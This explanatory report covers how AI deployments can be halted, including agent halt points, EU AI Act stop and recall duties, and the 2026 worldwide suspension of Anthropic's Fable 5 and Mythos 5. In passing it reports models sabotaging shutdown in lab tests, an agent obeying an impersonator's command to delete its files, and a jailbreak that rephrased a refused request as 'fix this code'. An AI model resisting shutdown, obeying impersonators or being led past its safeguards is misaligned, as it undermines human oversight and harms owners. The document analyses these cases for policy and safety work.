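# Stopping AI deployments locally without one controller over every copy

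## What it takes to stop an AI deployment, and why the reach of the switch matters

Stopping an AI deployment means halting a model that people already rely on, whether by pressing a button, revoking a password or cutting the power. Companies now let models buy goods, alter records and run code with little supervision, so the person who first sees one go wrong needs a way to stop it. But one model may serve thousands of organisations at once, and anyone who can switch it off for all of them can harm them all, by mistake or on purpose.

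### Models, copies and agents

An AI model is a computer program, usually trained on data, that turns inputs such as questions into outputs such as answers. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. A developer can load the same weights onto as many machines as it can afford. Each running instance is a copy, and stopping one leaves the others running.

Who can shut down every copy of a model depends on where its weights are. Users reach a hosted model over a network, while its weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, so the developer can, at least in principle, shut down every copy. That makes the developer a potential global controller, a single person or body that can decide alone to switch off every copy. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Releasing weights this way is irreversible,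 according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the developer cannot switch off the copies that other people run.

An agent is a model that acts through software tools. The model itself only produces output. As the legal scholar Oren Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026), when a user asks it to send an email, the model emits a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account sends the message. A deployment is a model put to use in a particular service, together with its software, tools, permissions and users. The local operator is the person or organisation that runs the deployment and is close enough to see what it does. A halt control is any means of stopping the deployment, from a button to a revoked credential.

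### Six places to stop a purchasing agent

A hypothetical company runs a group of medical clinics and has built a purchasing agent on a hosted model. The agent's program runs on a rented cloud server. Each night it reads the stock levels, uses the model to decide what to buy, places orders with suppliers and pays them from a company account. One evening a data error makes every clinic appear to be out of stock, and the agent starts ordering a year's supply of gloves and drugs. A purchasing clerk notices the orders.

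Perez identifies six places where someone could halt a running agent of this kind, and the clerk's employer controls only two of them. The first is the set of interfaces through which the program reaches its tools, so the company can cut the connection to the ordering system. The program may then retry or find another route, such as writing to the suppliers if it still has access to email. The second is the server on which the program runs, which the company can shut down directly or through the cloud operator. That halts this deployment and leaves the model available to its other users, but a person or an automatic recovery routine can start the program again on another machine.

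The model's provider usually controls two more places, the model and the servers it runs on. It can stop the model from generating more output, or stop the servers from answering requests. Neither step stops the program at the clinic company, which may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the model approved twelve orders before the stop, the program can still place all twelve.

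The scope of a stop is the number of copies, users or functions that one use of a halt control affects. If the provider blocks the clinic company's account, it affects one customer, but if it takes the model's servers offline, it affects every customer, including hospitals, banks and rival clinics whose agents were working properly. Scope therefore depends not only on where the stop is made but also heavily on how precisely the person making it can separate one user from another.

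The chips in the model's servers and their electricity supply are furthest from the clerk. A chip maker or a regulator could withhold access to processors, but today's export controls restrict only who may acquire chips, not their operation. Some engineers have proposed processors that need a licence to run, which expires unless somebody renews it. A utility or a data centre can cut the power, but this also stops any other work being done by equipment on that supply, and may corrupt the logs that investigators would need to find out what went wrong.

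Perez does not claim that the list is complete, and he warns against reading it as a shutdown sequence. It is mainly useful for showing how the controls are divided among different owners. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, prepared with help from more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, supports him. Its companion report on agents concludes that developers, deployers, platform providers and the open-source community are each responsible for different controls, and that "no single actor controls the full stack" (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)).

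Stopping the agent at any of the six places does not reverse what it has already done outside its own systems, such as sending messages or making payments. Records it altered stay that way until somebody corrects them. The clinic company will have to telephone suppliers, ask its bank to recover money and accept some losses. If a rule had held large payments for a few hours before they became final, the clerk could have prevented more of those losses.

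### Work that outlives the stop

A third category, between the finished payment and the order that never went out, is work that another system has accepted but not yet completed. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) constructs an example that is easy to adapt to the clinics. Suppose the agent has reserved ten thousand boxes of gloves and placed a message in a queue to confirm the purchase. The company cancels the task and receives an acknowledgement, revokes the agent's access token (a digital key), and sees the program exit. All three signals are accurate, but a worker program elsewhere can still turn the reservation into an order because the queue accepted the message before the company cancelled the task.

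Their remedy is a barrier, which they call a fence, at the point where an order takes effect. It makes the receiving system refuse anything that relies on withdrawn authority. In their tests, three runs that relied only on cancellation or on withdrawing authority let the late action through. The fence blocked it in four runs, including one after a restart. No outside provider took part, so the tests support the logic of the design but don't show whether suppliers would install such fences. If a supplier's system doesn't reliably report what it has accepted, the protocol returns "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't change that to a successful shutdown.

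Revoking too broadly can stop legitimate work. The worker program that confirms the agent's orders may also handle orders a pharmacist has placed by hand, and deleting the program would stop both. Zhu and Wang therefore let shared work continue if there is proof of a separate, current authorisation.

Their example also qualifies a more confident legal proposal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual "kill switch" that lets a user revoke an agent's authority and every credential derived from that authority, including those of any sub-agents to which the agent has delegated work. This would help the clinic company, which may not know how many sub-agents exist. But it may not stop an order that a supplier accepted yesterday, because the credential may never be checked again. The companion report of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* leaves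 to future study how to retire agents and end their sub-agents and background tasks.

None of these controls requires the model's consent, and a dependable stop should not. A command to shut down gives the model one more instruction to weigh against its task, and in laboratory tests some models have sabotaged a shutdown to finish their work. Those tests used staged situations, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Even if it is rare, a stop should act on the program through which the model operates, because withdrawing that program's credentials or connections works whatever the model produces. The agent must not be able to alter or bypass the control, which rules out giving it administrator rights over its own server.

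### Missed stops and wrongful stops

A halt control can fail its users in two opposite ways. The failure can be a missed stop, meaning a needed stop that came too late or never happened, or a wrongful stop, which somebody made by mistake, under pressure or for an improper purpose. The clinics lose money if nobody halts the purchasing agent tonight, but they may run out of insulin if somebody halts it next month without cause and nobody takes over the ordering.

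Perez illustrates both errors with an escalator. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where the steps caught him and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked emergency button beside them, and he died ten days later. Everyone present had the means and the right to stop the escalator. But because anyone can press the button, someone can also press it as a prank, and an abrupt halt can throw riders off their feet.

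Measures to prevent needless stops can make people less likely to stop a machine when they should. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicize its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing had caught in it. After McCluskey's death, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked, but it is consistent with the view that a stop button is of little use if nobody thinks to press it.

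Most recorded AI incidents are missed stops, since nothing stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez analysed. But these incidents came from a database of harms, which is unlikely to include many unnecessary stops.

The harm from a wrongful stop depends partly on what happens in the minutes after it. A system is in a safe state when it has halted without the halt causing harm. For the clinics, this requires someone with a current stock list and the authority to order by hand. Other deployments have less time. The first *Singapore Consensus* (2025), from the same series of meetings, gives driving as an example of a critical task that a specialised system would have to take over after a shutdown, and lists this handover among the reasons off-switches are hard to build.

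An outsider can also cause a wrongful stop by impersonating someone entitled to order it, so obeying every plausible command to stop makes a system easy to hijack as well as easy to halt. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

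### Four separate questions

The phrase "kill switch" covers several decisions that the clinic company, or a legislature, has to make separately. One is who may stop the system. The clerk sees the strange orders, the head of IT holds the passwords, and the model's provider can cut off the service without asking either of them. Another is how far the stop reaches. The clerk could be allowed to freeze new orders at her own company but not at any other.

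A stop also requires evidence, and a larger stop may require more. A single odd order might justify a pause of an hour, while a halt to all purchasing might need confirmation from the warehouse that the shelves are full. Finally, someone has to decide whether the stopped system may run again and on what conditions. If the clerk can restart the agent the next morning, a mistaken stop does little harm and she can act on suspicion, but if only a distant authority can restart it, a mistaken stop may last for weeks.

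Perez divides the subject a little differently, into what is technically possible, who has authority, what evidence triggers a stop and whose knowledge counts. The last matters in the clinic case because the clerk understands purchasing but not the model, while the provider's engineers know the model but not purchasing. A rule that counted only technical expertise would exclude the first and best sign of trouble, which comes from the clerk.

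### Twenty small switches or one large one

A calculation with invented numbers shows what changes with the scope of a stop. Suppose that 20 companies run purchasing agents on the same model, that a fault affects all of them, and that each company has its own switch. Each stops its agent in time with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 succeed is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times:

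0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

If 20 agents each have their own switch that works 99% of the time, and the switches fail independently, there is an 18% chance that at least one agent keeps running. If a single controller has one equally reliable switch for all 20, that chance is 1%.

A single switch for all 20 agents is much less likely to fail than at least one of 20 separate switches, but if it fails, all 20 agents are left running. When any of the separate switches fail, only one agent is left running about nine times in ten. The average number of agents left running is 20 × 0.01, or 0.2, in both cases.

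The better arrangement therefore depends on how the harm adds up. If one surviving agent can do all the damage, for example by spreading an attack to other networks, the comparison that matters is 0.82 against 0.99, which favours the single switch. But purchasing agents each spend their own company's money, so the average loss is the same under both arrangements, and the single switch adds a small chance of every company losing money at once.

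The same arithmetic applies to wrongful stops. If each holder of a switch has a 1% chance of using it wrongly in a given year, at least one of the 20 companies will wrongly stop its system in 18% of years, and usually only one will. The single controller will make this mistake in only 1% of years, but it will stop the systems at all 20 companies. A clinic group that loses its ordering system can borrow supplies from a neighbour only if the neighbour's system is still running.

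The weakest assumption here is that the companies succeed or fail independently. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that institutions' failures may be correlated when they depend on shared models or infrastructure. The 20 companies might all use the same monitoring product, and a defect in it would keep all of them from seeing a problem. In the extreme case, where they always succeed or fail together, the probability that all 20 stop rises from 0.82 to 0.99, and any failure leaves all 20 running. The separate switches then behave like the single switch, even though no one chose a global controller. A false alarm from the shared monitor would also stop all 20 at once.

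The 0.99 can also mask correlated failures. An operator may stop ordinary faults almost every time and still be unable to stop a fault that disables the agent and its monitor together. Local switches keep failures local only if the operators have separate ways of noticing trouble and separate means of acting on it.

A single controller may also make more mistakes than a local operator. It may see patterns across many customers that a local operator could not, which would help it notice when a deployment should be stopped. But it would know less about what each deployment was doing, and it would be a far more rewarding target for hackers, litigants and governments. Requiring several keyholders to agree before the switch works, known as k-of-n approval, makes it harder for one of them to misuse it, but each extra consent takes time while the agent keeps running.

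## The European Union's stop button for high-risk AI systems

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the organisation using a risky system makes the first decision to stop it and needs no one else's consent. The Act calls this organisation the deployer. It uses the system under its own authority, so it is usually the local operator. The provider develops the system and markets it under its own name. The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device.

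In the European Commission's online text of the AI Act, *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the people who oversee it a way to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. *Article 26* requires the deployer to suspend the system once the deployer has reason to consider that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Neither duty applies yet, because an amendment of July 2026 postponed both until December 2027 at the earliest.

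### A hospital that doubts its triage system

Suppose both duties already apply, and a private hospital uses a high-risk system to rank emergency patients by urgency. The system runs on its provider's servers, and 40 other hospitals use the same version. A nurse sees the system place several patients with chest pain near the bottom of the list.

Whoever the hospital assigns to oversee the system has the power to press the button. Article 26 requires that person to have the necessary competence, training and authority, but leaves the hospital free to organise the work. If the hospital assigns only an IT manager who goes home at six, the nurse must phone him after that to have the system stopped, while patients wait. Assigning the nurse in charge of each shift would avoid this delay.

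Article 14 also lets the overseer override a particular ranking, so she could move the chest-pain patients up without turning the system off. That may be enough for one odd result, but it doesn't help patients whose wrong ranking nobody has noticed. Staff who have worked with the system for months may no longer check it closely, a habit known as automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it.

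To suspend the system, the hospital needs only a reason to think that it may present a risk. The Act doesn't require a confirmed injury, permission from the provider or a regulator, or a second person's agreement. It does normally require at least two competent people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that picks faces out of a crowd, before a deployer acts on it. That requirement slows down acting on the system's output without making the system slower to stop.

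Oddly, the duty to suspend covers only risks that arise when the system is used according to its instructions. If the bad rankings came from staff entering data in the wrong field, the clause would not literally apply, although the hospital would still have good reason to stop.

The hospital's duty to notify others depends on whether the system has already done serious harm. If there is only a risk, the hospital must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale, without undue delay. Article 26 does not set an order for telling them or require the hospital to wait for them before suspending the system. If the hospital identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include a death or serious harm to someone's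 health, according to the definitions in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The hospital must also keep the logs under its control, generally for at least six months, which should help investigators work out what went wrong.

A drawback of telling the provider first is that the provider may be at fault. The likely justification is that the provider can act fastest for the other 40 hospitals, where the system is still running. The first hospital's suspension covers only its own use, and Article 26 does not require that hospital to warn the others.

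Whether the other hospitals hear of the problem depends largely on how the provider judges its own product. Under *Article 20*, in the European Commission's text, a provider with reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must immediately investigate the causes with the hospital that reported it, and inform the authorities. But it has to inform other deployers only if it suspects a breach, and a system can be dangerous without breaching the Act. On this wording, a provider that believes its system complies could spend days investigating while 40 hospitals go on using the rankings.

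If the nurse is wrong to stop the triage system, one hospital loses it for a while, and Article 26 sets no conditions that would delay its return. If she is right and the fault is general, the other hospitals depend on a warning that may come late. Because there are no conditions for restarting, a hospital with a full waiting room could also turn the system back on before anyone has found the cause.

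### What a regulator can order

A provider that hosts the system can disable it for all 41 hospitals, and a national authority can require the provider to do so. The authority first evaluates the system, and *Article 79*, in the European Commission's text, sets no deadline for that evaluation. If the authority finds that the system breaches the Act, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days, or less if other product law sets a shorter limit. The operator must then correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU, so an order from one country can change the systems that hospitals in another country use.

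If the operator does not act in time, the authority must take provisional measures in its national market, such as a ban or a recall, and notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. The period is 30 days for breaches of the Act's prohibitions. As Perez explains, once the EU has found a national measure against a non-compliant system justified, every member state must restrict the system.

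Other provisions cover cases that the main procedure does not fit. Article 82 lets the authority require measures to remove the risk when a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Article 83 applies to persistent formal failings, such as missing documents, and can also end in a recall. None of these procedures would help the nurse that evening, and legislators presumably didn't intend them to.

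A 2026 change may add another step. Only the Commission's AI Office now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, meaning one that can be the basis for many different products, unless an exception for sector regulators applies. If the triage provider were such a company, a national authority worried by the hospital's report would have to ask the AI Office to act against the provider. The Office would have up to four months just to say whether it intended to act. The hospital would stay under national supervision.

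No public authority may press the hospital's stop button. Perez reads the Act as containing two poorly connected sets of rules, one on the stopping mechanisms built into a system and one on its presence on the market, and as giving public authorities power only under the second. That power still reaches systems in use, because the Act's definition of a recall includes "disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. A regulator can therefore get a running system switched off, but only by ordering a company to do it.

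### The Commission's power over models

The Commission has a broader power over general-purpose models. Under *Article 93*, it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". *Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise these providers, although national authorities may ask it to act. One Commission decision could therefore affect every product in the EU that depends on the model, including triage systems in hospitals that had found no problems with them.

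The procedure leaves the Commission considerable discretion. It may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request, but it does not have to. If the provider offers commitments during that dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can choose whether to make them binding and close the matter. It can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. Article 93 does not set the same condition for a withdrawal or recall, although that step is more drastic.

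The Commission must still show that its request is necessary and appropriate, and Article 88 subjects its powers to the procedural guarantees in Article 94. These protect the provider, but Article 93 itself does not mention notifying a hospital that relies on the model or giving it time to find a replacement. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the Commission if they think its provider has broken the rules. This does not help a company that fears losing the model.

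Article 93 comes close to creating a single legal controller for the EU market, but the Commission depends on the provider to carry out its request. Perez puts the maximum fine for refusal at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider willing to pay could leave the model running, at least for a time. The power also applies only within the EU, and a provider can confine a withdrawal to Europe only if it can tell where its users are. It is also unclear how much a recall would achieve once customers hold their own copies of a model, because the Act's definition of recall refers to AI systems.

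Providers may also restrict or withdraw models on their own initiative. Those that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way of demonstrating compliance, promise to do so where necessary if a model's systemic risks are not acceptable. These risks include people losing the ability to shut the model down. But Perez points out that signatories decide for themselves what is acceptable.

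### The wider powers arrived first

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). This law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because of the product they belong to. The delay applies to the stop button, the hospital's duty to suspend and the provider's duty to correct or recall.

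The delay did not affect the powers of public authorities. Article 79, the other national procedures and the Commission's power over models have all applied since 2 August 2026. Regulators therefore received their powers at least 16 months before hospitals will have a legal right to a working stop button. For now, regulators can probably do little about a triage system under the national procedure, because they use it to check whether the system meets its obligations under the Act, and most of those do not apply yet. Other law, such as the rules on medical devices, applies in the meantime. Article 93 has applied for only two months, which is too short a time to show how the Commission will use it.

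Some systems may escape the duties for much longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy a triage system without a stop button in 2029 because another hospital bought the same model in 2027. The exemption spares providers from redesigning products already in use, but it also gives them a reason to avoid significant design changes.

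The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's duties, including the stop button requirement and the provider's duty to recall, where product law already gives equal or better protection. This power does not cover the hospital's duty to suspend. Machinery has moved further outside the Act, and factory robots and other AI-controlled machines will get their equivalent requirements through machinery law. The Commission must amend that law so that the new rules apply by August 2028.

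### Whether the hospital can carry out its duty

Perez objects that the Act leaves the meaning of "safe state" open. When the triage system stops, its screen could freeze on the last ranking, go blank or list patients by arrival time. A frozen list is risky because staff may keep trusting it, and a blank screen is safe only if enough nurses are free to assess patients themselves. Article 14's wording also concerns the state of the system, not the emergency department, which may be unable to cope even if the software halts cleanly.

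The best argument for leaving "safe" undefined is that no single definition could suit triage software, recruitment tools and border checks. Article 14 ties oversight to a system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider must assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation and describe them in its instructions, so a hospital can find out what the stop does before buying the system. Perez considers these requirements weak, partly because they apply before the system goes into use. Technical standards could supply more detail for each kind of product, but they were late, which was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Without that detail, the provider largely decides what counts as safe, although it may know little about staffing on a particular ward.

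A related criticism is that the duty to suspend can fall on someone who cannot stop the system. This matters little if the tool only ranks patients, since staff can ignore the rankings. But if the system also books scans and reassigns beds from the provider's servers, ignoring it would not cancel the bookings, and the hospital might not control the program that makes them.

Article 14 is meant to close this gap by making the provider supply the stop, and a recital to the Act adds that the system should have built-in constraints it cannot override. But the requirement to let overseers stop the system applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider may also choose measures for the deployer to implement, so the stop button could be an instruction to cut a network connection, which a nurse may not have the skill or password to follow.

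Perez's incident data partly support the criticism. In 35 incidents involving highly autonomous systems, nobody stopped the system although a stop would have been possible, and 30 of those cases lacked the technology rather than the legal authority. Most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents. Perez also regards his classification of autonomy as one of the least reliable parts of the study. The data therefore can't show how often a hospital would be unable to suspend a system, but they suggest that as systems act more on their own, a duty to suspend them will achieve little unless someone has built and tested a way to do it.

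### Korea and Vietnam

South Korea, unlike the EU, gives public officials the power to request an emergency shutdown. According to Perez, Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency do so to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The developer, provider or user who receives the request must comply unless there is good cause not to. But the minister responsible can only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function, so an agency might request a shutdown that the operator cannot carry out. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole government, with no dedicated body behind it, would work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

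Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, divides the job of stopping an AI system between companies and the state. After a serious incident, Article 12 requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension or recall without waiting for the company to fail to act. Perez considers this the most complete assignment of stopping duties he found in any country. Its weakness is that it relies on a serious incident, when someone may already have been harmed, whereas the European hospital must suspend use when it suspects a risk.

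Vietnam also treats older systems differently. Those already running when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authorities can still seek the suspension of any system that poses a risk of serious harm.

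## The worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every customer in the world, because a US government order was aimed at foreigners and the company could not tell which of its users were foreign. The government had no power over models like the European Commission's, so it used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. No customer regained access to either model for two weeks.

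### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model to defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead.

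Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way round some of these safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the matter with White House officials and the Treasury Secretary on 11 June, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened the next morning. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official recalls hours of failed attempts early on 12 June to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company describes a 1 pm call that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. In a third version, David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei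 refused. Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable* reproduces Sacks's account in full.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, describes it as a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm.

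Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because it had few users and the government knew who they were.

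### What the letter ordered

Anthropic called the order a suspension, but legally it was a licence requirement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company must obtain a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no licence and the requirement applied at once, so it had almost the same effect that evening as a suspension. However, it allowed the government to later reopen access for chosen customers by exempting them.

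Accounts also differ on how much the government explained. Perez describes the directive as unpublished and its legal basis as unstated. But according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and in it Lutnick cited two legal provisions. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, says he also gave a reason, the fear that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models. Anthropic complained that it received no specific details. These accounts are compatible if Lutnick named a danger without giving the facts behind it.

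It is less clear whether the government intended the shutdown to be worldwide. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, Commerce may have focused the order on foreigners mainly because it was using export controls, which deal with what leaves the country or reaches foreigners and so could hardly cover Americans at home.

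### How an export rule came to cover a chatbot

Commerce normally controls exports by publishing rules about types of goods, software and technology. An "is informed" letter instead lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement binds the company immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a rule. According to S&P Global (2026), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other departments did not review the Anthropic letter and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications.

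Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets the bureau require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The first is an odd basis for a rule covering citizens of every country, including allies. The law firm Mayer Brown could find no precedent for using these grounds to impose a worldwide requirement on every foreign person (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

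The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats that as an export to the foreigner's home country. For example, giving it to a French engineer who works in San Francisco on a temporary visa counts as an export to France. It no longer counts as an export if she becomes a lawful permanent resident.

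Whether export law applies to ordinary chatbot users depends on what the government is controlling. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes between the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave the provider's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees who handle them but not ordinary users. It might also exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

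Outputs are a harder case. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that Lutnick's letter names the two models but no class of answers, and identifies no controlled item the answers would help make.

Access is the weakest legal ground, although the government needed it for a general shutdown. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the controls already covered it. The wording of the rules is also a problem, because a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a person who receives an answer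 from Fable never sees its weights or code.

Commerce's best reply would probably be to cite distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training a rival on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If enough answers convey the model's abilities, access starts to resemble a transfer of the technology. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that engineers can also reconstruct source code, with difficulty, from the machine-readable version of a program, and the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version.

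Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. A company facing criminal and civil penalties on a Friday evening could not wait for a court to decide whether the order was lawful, so in practice the order worked either way.

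### Why Anthropic could not comply in part

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, explains why. Users sign up with an email address and a form that doesn't ask for citizenship. The provider can estimate where a connection comes from, but users can easily defeat this with a commercial VPN, which routes traffic through another country. Even reliable location data would not have been enough, because the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as users abroad.

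Business accounts add another difficulty. If the clinic company had run its purchasing agent on Fable 5, Anthropic would have seen one customer and a stream of requests, without knowing which clerk was behind them. To keep the company connected, Anthropic would have had to rely on it to check every employee's papers. After the order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider such controls, but nobody could have built them that night.

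Anthropic could, however, restrict access more narrowly. Weeks earlier, the government had asked it to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. According to Axios, it was also already keeping foreign adversaries away from its most advanced models. Fable's classifiers separated help with hacking from the model's other functions. But Anthropic could not restrict access by citizenship, as Lutnick's order required.

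The stop covered every customer but only two models. Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers could fall back on the weaker Opus 4.8 if their software could switch to it. Comparable models from other companies also stayed available. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Firefox maker Mozilla, reports results from one simulated cyberattack that the UK's AI Security Institute uses as a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, succeeded in three. The order could not affect the capable models that, according to Krikorian, two Chinese companies released for download at about the same time.

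An administration official told Axios that other models fell below the bar Mythos had set. The test had too few tries per model, ten, to refute that, and it did not include Mythos 5. But the government soon became cautious about other models too. OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, after what *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes as pressure from the administration.

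### The "fix this code" report

The technical dispute is about what Amazon's researchers did. CEPA (2026), a think tank on US-European relations, gives the fullest description. The researchers took open-source code with known security flaws, added code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security issues. When Fable refused, they asked it to "fix this code", and it complied. Anthropic acknowledges that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

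Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who concluded that the researchers had asked the sort of question defenders ask every day. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view of the evidence in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, although he thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when the government asked.

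Sacks defended the government's decision by citing Anthropic's own warning that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Since Fable was Mythos with guardrails, he argued, a hole in the guardrails might give the public Mythos. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". A US official told Axios that officials at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, and at the National Security Agency judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers consider both its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards may still have a gap that officials want closed.

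The public evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question, but most of it comes from Anthropic or from an expert the company chose. Weaker models found the same simple flaws in Amazon's samples, but this does not show what Fable would have found if asked to fix much harder code. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Kessler gave the committee no test results that contradict this, at least in S&P Global's account.

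The jailbreak may not have been the only concern. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. After the government approved a list of Mythos users, Anthropic added about 50 organisations to it, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Concern about who had Mythos would explain an order aimed at foreigners better than concern about Fable's classifiers does, though it would not explain why Britain's banks had to lose access too.

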